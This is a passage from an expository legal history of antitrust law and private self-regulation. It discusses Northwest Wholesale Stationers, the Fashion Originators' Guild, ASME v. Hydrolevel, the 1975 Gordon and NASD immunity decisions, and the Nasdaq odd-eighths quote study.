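Like Goldberg in *Silver*, Ferguson valued a hearing for the record it gives a court. He thought that if a body can cut off a member without giving reasons, its conduct is so likely to be anticompetitive that a court may condemn it outright. Judge Norris, dissenting, found this "rather curious" because a court can already learn why a defendant acted through pretrial discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. He added that *Silver* had required a hearing for purposes specific to the Exchange Act, and that state law ordinarily governs relations between a cooperative and its members. Oregon's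 cooperative statute left the terms of expulsion to the bylaws.

### Process neither condemns nor excuses

The federal government had supported Silver in 1963, but it sided with the cooperative in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery and Printing Co.* (1985). All seven justices who took part voted to reverse the Ninth Circuit.

Justice William Brennan first rejected the argument that Congress had given the cooperative a mandate to regulate itself. The U.S. Supreme Court had required a hearing in *Silver* because it had to reconcile the Sherman Act with a national policy that exchanges should police themselves. Section 4 of the Robinson-Patman Act expresses no such policy. It protects cooperatives only from price discrimination claims when they distribute their earnings. The Court therefore had no competing statute to reconcile with the Sherman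 Act, and no reason to ask whether the cooperative had stayed within its authority under such a statute.

That was reason enough to reject Ferguson's argument, but Brennan gave another. He wrote that "no amount of procedural protection would save" an expulsion that was illegal per se. He added that the lack of a hearing could not turn an expulsion that did not violate section 1 into a per se violation, because the antitrust laws do not themselves require joint ventures to provide process.

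The decision resolved the inconsistency between the main text of *Silver* and its footnotes in favor of the text. For bodies without a regulatory statute, Justice Brennan also came to Stewart's earlier position that whether a defendant acted arbitrarily does not determine whether it restrained trade. *Silver* survived but had little practical effect, because its rule applied to bodies with a statutory duty to regulate themselves, and the most prominent of these, the securities exchanges, had been required to provide hearings since 1975 anyway.

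### When expulsion is illegal per se

Pacific could still have won if its expulsion belonged among the boycotts that courts condemn without further inquiry. The U.S. Supreme Court found that its earlier boycott cases had generally involved firms trying to put competitors at a disadvantage by denying them relationships they needed, or by pressing suppliers or customers to do so. Often the victim lost a supply, facility or market it needed to compete. The boycotters frequently dominated their market and generally had no plausible argument that their conduct made the market more efficient.

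A boycott need not have all these features to be illegal per se. But Brennan required a plaintiff challenging expulsion from a purchasing cooperative to show that the cooperative has market power, or exclusive access to something rivals need to compete effectively. Without that showing, the rule of reason applies. Cooperatives tend to help small shops by giving them bulk prices and a shared warehouse, and they need rules and some means of enforcing them to function. A duty to report changes of ownership, for instance, may help a cooperative keep track of whether its members can pay.

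Pacific had not tried to meet the threshold because it relied on the missing hearing, and the few figures in the record suggest that it would have struggled. Its sales in fiscal 1978 were about $7.6 million, compared with $5.8 million for the entire cooperative. It received about $10,000 in rebates in its last year as a member, or roughly 0.13 percent of those sales. It could also still buy from the cooperative at the ordinary price. Brennan acknowledged in a footnote that worse terms might justify per se treatment if they put a competitor at a severe disadvantage, but nothing in the record indicated such a disadvantage.

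The decision changed the law on boycotts as well as the law on hearings. By Brennan's account, *Silver* had treated the cutoff as presumptively illegal because the Exchange was so dominant that losing its members' wires would devastate a dealer. Goldberg had required only that the members jointly withheld something their competitor needed. The Exchange's cutoff would be presumptively illegal under either test, but a similar exclusion by a small trade association might be presumptively illegal only under Goldberg's.

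The threshold gives up some of the simplicity for which the per se rule exists. A plaintiff now has to present evidence about the market before the court will decide whether to skip a full inquiry into it. The justices acknowledged this and suggested that the trial judge might have needed more detail than he had. Still, the change makes sense for self-regulation, because few associations could enforce their rules if every expulsion were presumptively illegal.

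The protection is weakest for the bodies most able to regulate a trade. A stationer expelled from a cooperative of 100 members can buy elsewhere. But an association probably has the power that Brennan described if every important firm belongs to it or customers insist on its approval. One of his examples of an illegal boycott was *Radiant Burners* (1961). In that case, a maker of gas heaters alleged that a trade association and its members had denied it a seal of approval, and that gas companies would not supply its customers without one.

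The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit without declaring the expulsion lawful. The Ninth Circuit had never reviewed the trial judge's rule-of-reason conclusion.

### The dress designers' courts

A trade association with a much more elaborate procedure had lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). The Guild's members made medium-priced and expensive women's dresses. Other manufacturers copied their designs and usually sold the copies for less. Neither patent nor copyright protected the designs, so in 1932 the designers formed the Guild to stop what they called "style piracy".

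Members registered their designs with the Guild and refused to sell to any retailer that stocked copies. The Guild sent "shoppers" into stores to look for copies. It circulated white cards naming the retailers who cooperated and red cards naming those who did not. It also audited its members' books to catch sales to red-carded stores, which carried heavy fines. One member paid $1,500 and learned that another violation would cost $5,000. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supply.

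The Guild's trial and appellate tribunals decided whether a particular dress was a copy, so an accused retailer could dispute the charge, an opportunity Silver was later denied. Justice Hugo Black counted the tribunals against the Guild, calling it "in reality an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for interstate commerce and punished violations outside the courts. He also wrote that the reasonableness of the Guild's methods was no defense, just as the reasonableness of the prices is no defense in a price-fixing case. Stewart later cited this passage in *Silver*.

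According to Judge Learned Hand (1940), in *Fashion Originators Guild v. Federal Trade Com'n*, the Guild offered evidence that copyists had obtained designs through bribery and burglary, and that its program had benefited the whole industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, refused to hear this evidence. The appeals court therefore assumed that everything the Guild offered to prove was true, and still ruled against it. Once a design had gone on sale, anyone was free to copy it, and Hand thought competitors could not combine to shut people out of a lawful business, whatever the benefits. He did let members refuse to deal with retailers who knowingly bought dresses whose designs had been obtained by crime, by breach of contract, or before publication.

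*Fashion Originators' Guild* easily fits the 1985 test. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the FTC's finding that the Guild's members sold more than 60 percent of women's garments wholesaling at $10.75 and above in 1936. Hand used the Guild's lower figure of 42 percent for dresses above that price in 1935. On either figure, many retailers could hardly do without the members' dresses. Fair tribunals could spare retailers who had not sold copies, but a boycott of lawful competitors was illegal even if it was accurate.

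### A standards body answers for its volunteers

Self-regulation can also go wrong when a few insiders use a respectable body for their own purposes. This happened at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members that published over 400 codes and standards. The codes were advisory, but 46 states had adopted the one for boilers, and products that did not comply were hard to sell.

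The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a short time delay, which prevented bubbling water from shutting the boiler down unnecessarily. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, a customer of McDonnell & Miller.

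The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) show how easily a company could use a standards body against a competitor. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied, worded to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed the letter, and ASME's staff routinely forwarded it to Hardin. He treated his answer as "unofficial", which let him write it without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking its accuracy and sent it on ASME stationery.

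The reply implied that a time delay was dangerous. This did not follow from the code, since a device mounted high enough in the boiler could cut off the fuel in time even with a short delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the ASME code.

Hydrolevel complained in 1972, and ASME referred the complaint to the subcommittee, which James now chaired. The subcommittee voted to confirm part of the original letter. The parent committee then wrote to Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the original letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the affair in 1974, another ASME committee investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter and commended him for being forthright. His role came out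 only when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

Hydrolevel sued ASME and the companies connected to the two men, and the companies settled. Before trial, Hydrolevel sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. A jury found ASME liable, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result by six votes to three, with Justice Harry Blackmun writing for five of the six. ASME had argued that it should be liable only for conduct it had approved or that served its own interests. Blackmun held that it was liable for whatever its agents did with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders reasonably believed they spoke for ASME. James and Hardin could do so much damage because their opinion had ASME's reputation behind it.

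Blackmun reasoned that if a standards body were liable only for misconduct it had endorsed, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its committees. Liability for apparent authority gives it a reason to supervise them, which it can do better than anyone they might injure. ASME's nonprofit status made no difference. Several other standards bodies, including the National Fire Protection Association, had filed briefs supporting ASME. Their concern is understandable, because such organizations depend on volunteers from industry, who have the expertise but usually also have an employer with something to gain. Under the ruling, an organization that doesn't manage those conflicts of interest risks liability.

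### What a hearing is still good for

An unsupervised body therefore does not violate federal antitrust law merely by skipping hearings. But skipping them may weaken its defense if someone challenges an expulsion under the rule of reason, because its purpose then matters. In *Northwest*, Pacific claimed that the members had known about the change of ownership all along and used the bylaw as a pretext for retaliation. The U.S. Supreme Court called such a motive "more troubling" and said that a court might infer an intent to suppress competition if the expulsion had no substantial connection with the purposes that justify a cooperative.

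A hearing in 1978 would have produced better evidence on this point than ambiguous minutes. The cooperative would have had to name the bylaw, Pacific would have answered that everybody knew, and the cooperative would have had to explain why formal notice mattered. Judge Norris was right that discovery can uncover a defendant's reasons, but it works poorly if nobody wrote them down and the witnesses now have a stake in the answer. A record helps the body only if its reasons were good, because it can also preserve proof of a bad motive.

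In *Hydrolevel*, ASME had a routine for inquiries, a committee for complaints and another for professional conduct, but none of them stopped the misconduct. Hardin answered a letter he had helped write, and James took part in handling a complaint about his own scheme. These facts suggest that a hearing protects against such abuse only if the people who decide have no commercial interest in the result and can find out who has one. These precautions also reduce a standards body's risk of treble damages, since it cannot escape liability by showing that it did not know about the misconduct.

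State law may require a hearing even where antitrust law does not. In *Silver*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited state cases, many of them about unions and benevolent societies, in which courts had made private associations pay damages for unfair procedure without considering whether the expulsion was otherwise justified. *Northwest* interpreted only federal antitrust law and did not affect those decisions. State law varies, however, and an association's duties may depend on its own bylaws.

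## Gordon and NASD (1975): when supervision displaces antitrust law

In *Silver*, the SEC had no power to review what the Exchange had done, and the Court did not say how it would rule if the SEC had such power. On June 26, 1975, the Court decided two cases in which the SEC had power over the challenged conduct, and it found implied immunity in both. *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* was about the commissions brokers charged investors, and *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (*NASD*) was about restrictions on trading in mutual fund shares. Much of the conduct in both cases would otherwise have been illegal per se.

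The federal government argued on both sides of both cases. In *Gordon*, the Justice Department asked the Court to let the antitrust suit proceed, and the SEC asked it to uphold the dismissal. In *NASD*, the Justice Department was the plaintiff, and the SEC supported the defendants on seven of the eight counts.

### A price agreement from 1792

According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the brokers who founded the New York Stock Exchange in 1792 agreed to charge a commission of at least a quarter of one percent. The Exchange had minimum commissions from then on and enforced them strictly. In 1913 a House committee reported that the Exchange suspended members for one to five years for a first violation and expelled them for a second. A former president of the Exchange told the committee that undercutting the rate was "one of the most infamous crimes"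 a member could commit against the others. The committee recognized that the rule was meant to prevent competition, but did not recommend abolishing it because it thought most of the rates were reasonable and feared that price competition would worsen service and encourage speculation.

When Congress wrote the Exchange Act, it knew that the Exchange fixed commission rates. Samuel Untermyer, the 1913 committee's chief counsel, told senators that the Exchange could charge "all that the traffic will bear" and urged them to give the new agency control over commission levels. Section 19(b) of the Act listed 12 subjects on which the SEC could change an exchange's rules, and the ninth was "the fixing of reasonable rates of commission". The exchange set the rates, but the SEC could seek a change it thought necessary to protect investors or ensure fair dealing. It had to ask the exchange to make the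 change first. If the exchange refused, the SEC could impose the change after a hearing.

This provision was hard to reconcile with antitrust law. In *United States v. Trenton Potteries Co.* (1927), the Court had held that competitors who fix prices violate the Sherman Act even if the prices are reasonable. In 1934, Congress gave the SEC power to ensure that the prices brokers had agreed on were reasonable.

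### Two answers from the Seventh Circuit

Investors first brought this conflict to the Supreme Court in *Kaplan v. Lehman Brothers* (1967). Shareholders of five mutual funds had sued the Exchange and five member firms over commission rates. The schedule gave no discount for size, so a mutual fund paid 100 times as much to trade 10,000 shares of a stock as a small investor paid to trade 100. The Seventh Circuit held the rates immune because the SEC could change them, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Chief Justice Warren, dissenting, wrote that the public paid more than $1.2 billion a year in commissions on the Exchange.

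The shareholders argued that the SEC's power was a poor substitute for antitrust law because the SEC did not have to review the rates, and nothing in the Exchange Act specifically required it to apply a competitive standard if it did. They also claimed that exchanges could work without minimum rates, so immunity was not "necessary" as *Silver* required. Warren took no final position on these arguments, but he thought they deserved a full hearing, with the Solicitor General (the Justice Department's lawyer before the Court) taking part, because no antitrust agency had represented the public in the case.

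The Seventh Circuit soon became more cautious. In *Thill Securities Corp. v. New York Stock Exchange* (1970), a case about a rule that forbade members to share commissions with nonmembers, it held that the "mere possibility of SEC review" did not give the Exchange "an impregnable shield of antitrust immunity". It sent the case back for evidence on whether the SEC actually reviewed the rule, how the rule affected competition, and whether the Exchange Act could work without it.

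*Securities Regulations and Antitrust Laws* (Israel, Singer and colleagues, 1975) describes *Kaplan* and *Thill* as the two approaches open to the Supreme Court in *Gordon*. An exchange only had to point to the SEC's power over a rule under *Kaplan*, but might have to prove at trial that the rule was needed under *Thill*.

### The SEC brings fixed commissions to an end

In early 1971, Richard Gordon sued the New York and American stock exchanges and two brokerage firms on behalf of small investors, seeking $1.5 billion in treble damages. While his case was pending, the SEC abolished the fixed commission rates he was challenging.

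The SEC did little about commissions in its early years and let several increases pass without comment. In 1958, it began to study whether the New York Stock Exchange's rates were reasonable. The next year, the Exchange agreed to lower some of them and to give the SEC more notice of future changes. The SEC's 1963 *Special Study* found that the rigid schedule had led brokers to compete indirectly, for example by giving large customers special services, and that nobody had worked out clear criteria for a reasonable rate.

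From 1968 the SEC pressed for specific changes, and the exchanges introduced a discount for orders of more than 1,000 shares. In 1971 the SEC had them allow negotiated commissions on the part of an order above $500,000, and in 1972 it lowered that threshold to $300,000. It also allowed some increases. In 1970 it let the New York Stock Exchange add a temporary service charge to orders of fewer than 1,000 shares because member firms were losing money. In 1973 it approved another increase for similar reasons, but announced that it would end fixed commissions after April 30, 1975, if the exchanges did not do so themselves.

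The New York Stock Exchange and others refused, so the SEC adopted a rule in January 1975 that prohibited fixed commissions for public customers from May 1. Brokers who executed trades for other members on the exchange floor could keep fixed rates for another year. Defenders of fixed rates had warned of ruinous price wars, which are most likely when a large share of an industry's costs is fixed and bigger firms have much lower costs. The SEC found neither condition in brokerage. It also doubted the defenders' claim that large investors had been subsidizing small ones.

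Congress wrote the ban into the Exchange Act that June, but let the SEC permit fixed commissions again under certain conditions. From November 1976, for instance, the SEC would have to find that the rates were reasonable in relation to brokers' costs and did not burden competition unnecessarily. When the Supreme Court ruled three weeks later, the main practical question in *Gordon* was whether the exchanges owed damages for earlier years.

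### Why the Court saw a conflict

All nine justices voted for immunity in *Gordon*. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Supreme Court, said it was the "different case" that *Silver* had mentioned. The SEC could not have restored Harold Silver's wires, but it could change any commission rate.

His main argument was that the exchanges could not obey both securities law and antitrust law. Under section 19(b)(9), the SEC could decide that a fixed commission was fair and leave it in place. If antitrust law also applied, brokers who charged that commission would owe treble damages. The SEC's power to supervise "reasonable" fixed rates would then be useless, since every fixed rate would be illegal.

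Antitrust law and SEC regulation could still conflict in 1975, even though both by then prohibited fixed commissions. The SEC had reached that position gradually, and for reasons that an antitrust court could not have considered. It approved the 1973 rate increase partly because it feared that failing brokerage firms would harm their customers. A judge applying the per se rule would have had to end fixed rates at once, regardless of the firms' financial condition. Congress had also left the SEC free to reinstate fixed rates. Blackmun therefore expected antitrust courts and the SEC to apply different standards. Antitrust law protects only competition, while the SEC must also consider the economic health of investors, the exchanges and the securities industry.

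The Justice Department argued that the Court needed a trial to determine whether exchanges could operate without fixed commissions. Blackmun replied that the Department had confused the merits of fixed commissions with the legal question of whether an antitrust suit would interfere with the SEC's supervision. A court could answer that legal question from the statute and the SEC's record. The factual question of whether fixed commissions were desirable, or even necessary, would matter only if there was no immunity. The Supreme Court expressly declined to follow *Thill* insofar as the Seventh Circuit had made immunity depend on proof that the particular rule was needed.

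This made immunity much more useful to an exchange. *Silver* had required that implied repeal be "necessary to make the Securities Exchange Act work", which left some doubt about whether the immunity or the exchange's rule had to be necessary. After *Gordon*, only the immunity had to be necessary, so the exchange did not have to show that its rule served any purpose. It could win without a trial even though its regulator had concluded that the rule was harmful.

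Blackmun also refused to make immunity depend on a formal order from the SEC. The Justice Department conceded that the exchanges would not have been liable if the SEC had ordered them to fix commissions. In a footnote, Blackmun treated the SEC's long scrutiny and approval of the rates as equivalent to such an order. The SEC had sometimes been evasive about its approval. In 1972, a Senate subcommittee complained that the agency had told a court it had merely failed to object to new rates the year before, a position that would have prevented judicial review. A federal appeals court rejected that position in another case, and the SEC appears to have abandoned it by the time of *Gordon*.

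A court can avoid contradictory rulings without granting immunity by pausing the antitrust suit until the agency has ruled. The Supreme Court did this in *Ricci v. Chicago Mercantile Exchange* (1973), in which a trader accused a commodity exchange of unlawfully taking away his membership. The agency supervising the exchange would first decide whether the exchange had broken its own rules or the Commodity Exchange Act, and the antitrust court would then decide how that decision affected the suit. Blackmun saw no use for this approach in *Gordon*, because nobody disputed that the statute covered commission rates or that the SEC had reviewed them.

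### Two warnings about unused power

In two concurring opinions in *Gordon*, justices cautioned against reading the decision too broadly. Justice William O. Douglas, a former SEC chairman, wrote that a statutory power of review could not justify immunity by itself. He would displace antitrust law only where something equivalent protected the public's interest in competition. The SEC had to be "actively and aggressively exercising its powers", and he was satisfied that it had been.

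Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed that a "reserve power of oversight" over exchange rules did not necessarily make those rules immune. But he relied on the statute more than on the SEC's record. Congress knew in 1934 that exchanges fixed commissions, and it put the practice under the SEC's supervision instead of forbidding it. Stewart inferred that Congress considered fixed commissions consistent with the Exchange Act until the SEC ruled otherwise.

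The difference did not matter in *Gordon*, where the SEC had both a specific power and a long record of using it. It would matter if Congress had authorized a practice but the agency had not regulated it. On Douglas's view, the practice would have no immunity, but Stewart's reasoning could still support immunity because Congress had already chosen to allow it.

### The missing market in mutual fund shares

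A mutual fund invests its shareholders' money in a portfolio of securities. It must buy back its shares on demand at roughly their net asset value, which is each share's portion of the portfolio's value. To replace the money it pays out, it continuously sells new shares through a wholesaler, called the principal underwriter, and dealers under contract with it. In 1975 most funds added a sales charge to the price of new shares.

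That charge creates a gap between what sellers receive and what buyers pay. Suppose an investor leaving a fund redeems shares at their net asset value of $10, while a new investor pays $10.80 a share. A broker who matched the two at $10.40 would leave each 40 cents a share better off, before the broker's fee. Gonzo (1975), in *SEC Regulation as a Pervasive Regulatory Scheme*, summarizes the Justice Department's argument that such a secondary market (trading in shares that investors already own) could benefit both sides.

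Almost no such market existed. The Justice Department blamed the industry and sued the NASD along with several funds, underwriters and brokerage firms. Seven counts challenged restrictions in the contracts between funds, underwriters and dealers. Antitrust lawyers call such restrictions vertical because they bind firms at different stages of distribution. Some required dealers to charge the full public price even when they were only acting as brokers between two investors. Others barred them from trading the shares with other dealers. The remaining count, Count I, alleged a horizontal conspiracy, meaning one among competitors, by the NASD and its members to keep a secondary market from developing. About 50 private suits followed, all filed as class actions on behalf of investors.

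The industry could point to real abuses in its past. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, most funds before 1940 calculated a new price when the stock exchanges closed but did not apply it until a set hour the next day. When the market had risen, anyone who knew both prices could buy at the old one in the meantime. Insiders, who often paid no sales charge, could then redeem the shares for a guaranteed profit at the expense of the other shareholders. The SEC calculated that one fund's existing shareholders had lost about $133,000 this way in a single day. Bootleg dealers, who had no contract with the fund, also bought shares from departing investors for slightly more than the fund would pay and resold them below the official price.

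Only the insiders' trading clearly abused other shareholders. The bootleg dealers were competing on price, although they threatened the sales network that brought new money into the funds. The SEC had already stopped the insiders by requiring funds, from 1968 on, to fill orders at a price calculated after the orders came in. By 1975, the restrictions on the secondary market therefore served mainly to protect the funds' sales network from cheaper competition.

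### What the Investment Company Act allowed

The defendants relied on the Investment Company Act of 1940, the main federal statute on mutual funds. Section 22(d) forbids dealers to sell fund shares to the public below the official price, and everyone agreed that obeying this rule could not violate antitrust law. The industry claimed that the section also covered a firm acting as a broker. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority in *NASD*, rejected that claim and refused to read the section broadly to create an immunity that Congress had not written. The Act defines a dealer as someone who trades for his own account and a broker as someone who trades for others, and many firms do both. The SEC's general counsel had explained as early as 1941 that the price rule applied only when a firm acted as a dealer.

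The industry did better with section 22(f), which lets a fund restrict the "transferability or negotiability" of its shares only if it discloses the restriction in its registration statement and the restriction does not conflict with any SEC rules protecting the fund's shareholders. The Justice Department thought this covered only restrictions printed on the share certificates. Powell held that it also covered the contracts through which funds controlled their dealers, because the bootleg market had grown out of the distribution system. He concluded that Congress had let funds adopt such restrictions and had given the SEC the final say over them.

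The SEC had never made a rule under section 22(f), so the Justice Department argued that antitrust law had no actual regulation to conflict with. Powell replied that this misread the section. An earlier draft would have let the SEC prohibit transfer restrictions, and discussion in Congress had left unclear whether existing ones would stay valid unless the SEC specifically disapproved them. The final text resolved this by allowing disclosed restrictions unless the SEC objected. Powell therefore saw the SEC's failure to object for more than three decades as "an informed administrative judgment" that the restrictions were appropriate.

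He found some support for this in the record. SEC reports had discussed the contracts' effect on the secondary market. In 1971 the agency had relied on similar contracts to decide in what capacity a firm was trading, without suggesting that they were improper. The Supreme Court held the vertical restrictions immune because the SEC's power to permit such agreements would be ineffective if the Sherman Act condemned them outright.

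### Immunity from pervasive regulation

Section 22(f) did not authorize the conspiracy alleged in Count I, so Powell relied instead on the SEC's authority over the NASD as a whole. The NASD had to submit proposed rule changes to the SEC, which could also order changes itself. The SEC had to consider the public interest and had often taken competition into account. Powell held that regulation this "pervasive" was enough to imply immunity for the conduct in Count I. In *Gordon*, the exchanges had not claimed immunity on this basis, and Blackmun had left the question open.

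By this stage, the Justice Department said it objected to unofficial interpretations of the NASD's rules, and to other efforts by the NASD and its members to discourage a secondary market, rather than to the rules themselves. The complaint alleged, for example, that the NASD had sent members misleading information about the legality of brokering fund shares and had suppressed price quotations. Powell saw no meaningful difference between a rule and the NASD's interpretation of it, since the SEC oversaw both. He described the remaining activities as "ancillary" to the vertical restrictions he had just held immune. The SEC could stop them if they interfered with its policy, and an antitrust suit might subject the defendants to "duplicative and inconsistent standards".

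This part of the decision offers more protection than *Gordon*. An exchange relying on *Gordon* needed a statutory provision about the practice in question, but under *NASD* the agency's general control over a self-regulator could be enough, at least for conduct closely connected with practices the agency had accepted. In *Silver*, Judge Waterman had noticed a clause in the Maloney Act that gave its provisions priority over conflicting laws, but Powell did not rely on it. According to Gonzo, some observers had thought the clause already gave the NASD antitrust immunity. Congress repealed it in 1975.

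### White's dissent

The vote in *NASD* was five to four. Justice Byron White dissented, joined by Douglas, Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. Stewart voted with Powell. He and Brennan had signed the same concurrence in *Gordon*, decided the same day, but they disagreed about what it meant for *NASD*.

White agreed with much of Powell's interpretation of the two sections but not with the conclusion. The Court had repeatedly held that an agency's approval of a transaction did not make it immune. In *California v. Federal Power Commission* (1962), for example, a gas company merger could still be challenged under antitrust law even though the agency had considered competition before approving it. White would have implied immunity only where Congress had clearly replaced antitrust law with a different competitive standard and told an agency to enforce it. He thought *Gordon* met this test, because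 "reasonable" fixed commissions made no sense under the Sherman Act. But Section 22(f) did not mention prices or refusals to deal, and it did not require the SEC to consider competition.

White also denied that the SEC had exercised the judgment Powell attributed to it. The SEC had never formally approved the restrictions or explained why funds needed them. Until recently, he wrote, it had left investors to "the tender mercies of the industry itself". In November 1974 it had asked the NASD to prohibit contracts that stopped brokers from matching investors' orders at competitive prices. White found it odd that the majority thought immunity for such restrictions essential when the SEC itself wanted to end some of them.

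That last point is not very strong, because the SEC had also abolished the fixed commissions in *Gordon*, where White voted for immunity. In both cases, the majority was protecting the agency's power to decide when and how to introduce competition. White's objection to inferring approval from silence is harder to answer. An agency may leave a practice alone because it has studied the practice and found it useful, but also because it is short of staff or has not paid attention. Powell could cite reports in which the SEC discussed the restrictions, but no proceeding in which it weighed their cost to investors.

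### Did NASD relax the need for active supervision?

The two decisions differ most in how actively the SEC had supervised the conduct at issue. In *Gordon*, it had spent more than 15 years studying commissions, holding hearings and ordering changes. In *NASD*, it had mostly accepted what the funds disclosed, and the majority thought that was enough for immunity. Until the Court drew four factors from these cases in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether immunity still required active supervision.

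Gonzo read *NASD* to mean that Congress can create immunity simply by giving an agency jurisdiction over a practice, whether or not the agency uses it. On this reading, Douglas's demand for aggressive review was only one justice's opinion, and *Gordon* might have little influence beyond fixed commissions, which had just ended. The majority's treatment of the vertical restrictions supports her, since Powell called it a mistake to ask whether the SEC had regulated enough. Its treatment of Count I supports her even more. The Justice Department had referred to informal and secret activities by the NASD, and the SEC can hardly have approved the secret ones, but the majority found it sufficient that the SEC could monitor and stop such conduct.

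Israel and colleagues read *NASD* more narrowly. They suggested that immunity based on pervasive regulation might protect only conduct closely related to practices that were already immune. In other cases, courts would probably follow *Gordon* and ask whether the agency had specific power over the conduct and had used it. Under their "shifting emphasis" test, which combined the two cases, the less thoroughly an agency regulates a field, the more clearly Congress must have recognized the particular restraint.

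Less than six weeks after the two decisions, the Second Circuit reached a result that fits this narrower reading. In *Jacobi v. Bache & Co.* (1975), salespeople at brokerage firms challenged New York Stock Exchange rules that excluded the 1970 service charge from the calculation of their pay. The SEC had allowed the charge and held hearings, but had taken no official action on how firms should treat it when paying their staff. Judge Henry Friendly found no immunity, because the SEC had no express power over the pay rule and had not reviewed it. The Exchange still won, because Friendly applied the rule of reason and found the restriction reasonable given the firms' financial difficulties.

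The narrower reading seems better for the vertical restrictions in *NASD*. Section 22(f) made disclosed restrictions permissible unless the SEC objected, so the SEC's silence had a legal effect that an agency's silence usually lacks. Under a statute that required an agency to approve a rule before it took effect, a failure to act would prove much less. But Count I is hard to explain on the narrower reading. Powell treated supervision as relevant, saying that the SEC's record showed "no laxity", but he asked whether the agency was overseeing the field, not whether it had examined the particular conduct.

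### After the 1975 amendments

The broader reading mattered to the stock exchanges because Congress had just changed how the SEC supervised them. In *Public Law 94-29* (1975), Congress set out to make the SEC's authority over all self-regulatory organizations uniform. Gonzo observed that it did so largely by extending to exchanges the system that already applied to the NASD. If that system was pervasive enough to protect the NASD, it should protect exchanges too. She concluded that exchanges' rules and practices were now completely exempt from antitrust suits, though she acknowledged that courts might not agree. As further evidence that Congress intended this exemption, she cited the amendments' requirement that the SEC consider competition and the additional opportunities they gave people to challenge its decisions in court.

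But Congress had also passed the amendments to remove barriers to competition, and it did not write the exemption Gonzo inferred. Israel and colleagues cited a Senate committee, which had reported that the amendments would not change the relationship between antitrust and securities law. They thought *Gordon* would now protect exchange rules that the SEC actively supervised, but recognized that even this protection was hard to reconcile with the committee's report and the many cases disfavoring implied repeal.

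Powell later declined to extend antitrust immunity based on pervasive regulation to another field. In *National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross* (1981), a hospital sued Blue Cross, a health insurer, under antitrust law, and Blue Cross claimed immunity under a federal statute on health care planning. Powell held for a unanimous Supreme Court that the statute did not repeal antitrust law for every action taken in response to the planning process. Local planning under that statute was voluntary, whereas the SEC could order the NASD to change its rules.

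## The Nasdaq odd-eighths case (1994 to 1998): price coordination in a supervised market

In the 1975 *NASD* case, Justice Powell relied on the SEC's power to monitor the association and stop conduct that hurt investors. An unwritten pricing practice among dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD owned and regulated, later tested that reasoning. The practice raised the cost of trading in most of the larger stocks. The NASD had evidence of it by 1990 but did not investigate. The public learned of it in 1994 from two economists.

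### What the missing eighths cost investors

Dealers on Nasdaq, called market makers, each quote a bid, the price at which they will buy a stock, and a higher ask, the price at which they will sell it. The average stock had 11 market makers in the mid-1990s. The inside spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask among them. An ordinary investor bought at the lowest ask and sold at the highest bid, so the inside spread was a cost of trading, on top of any commission.

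Prices at the time moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. The even eighths are whole dollars, quarters, halves and three-quarters, and the odd eighths are the prices between them, such as $20⅛. If every dealer avoids odd eighths, the inside spread, which is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, can't fall below 25 cents.

Suppose the best bid is $20 and the best ask is $20¼. An investor who buys 1,000 shares pays $20,250 and would get back $20,000 by selling them at once. If one dealer lowered its ask to $20⅛, the shares would cost $20,125, so the lack of an odd-eighth quote costs this investor $125.

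Dealers also had a reason to care about each other's quotes, because each dealer usually filled its own customers' small orders at the best prices on the screen, even when only its competitors were quoting those prices. A dealer who lowered the best ask by an eighth therefore reduced what every other dealer earned but gained few of their customers.

### The study and the rival explanations

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded stocks and found virtually no odd-eighth quotes in 70 of them, including Apple Computer. They found that neither differences in trading activity nor the use of coarser prices to speed up bargaining explained the pattern, and they asked whether the dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

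Newspapers reported the study on May 26 and 27, 1994. In *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found that on May 27 dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average inside spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. Christie and colleagues also found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched together.

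The press reports may not have been the only cause. On May 24, more than 100 representatives of market makers had attended a meeting at the investment bank Bear Stearns, where an NASD executive urged them to narrow their spreads. Either way, spreads fell much faster than the cost of dealing in these stocks could have.

Other economists thought the market's structure could explain the missing odd-eighth quotes. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, pointed to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer who matches the best displayed price. A dealer then gains little by quoting a better price, so spreads can stay wide without collusion. He found that the stocks' economic characteristics explained which ones lacked odd-eighth quotes, and that the pattern was stable over time.

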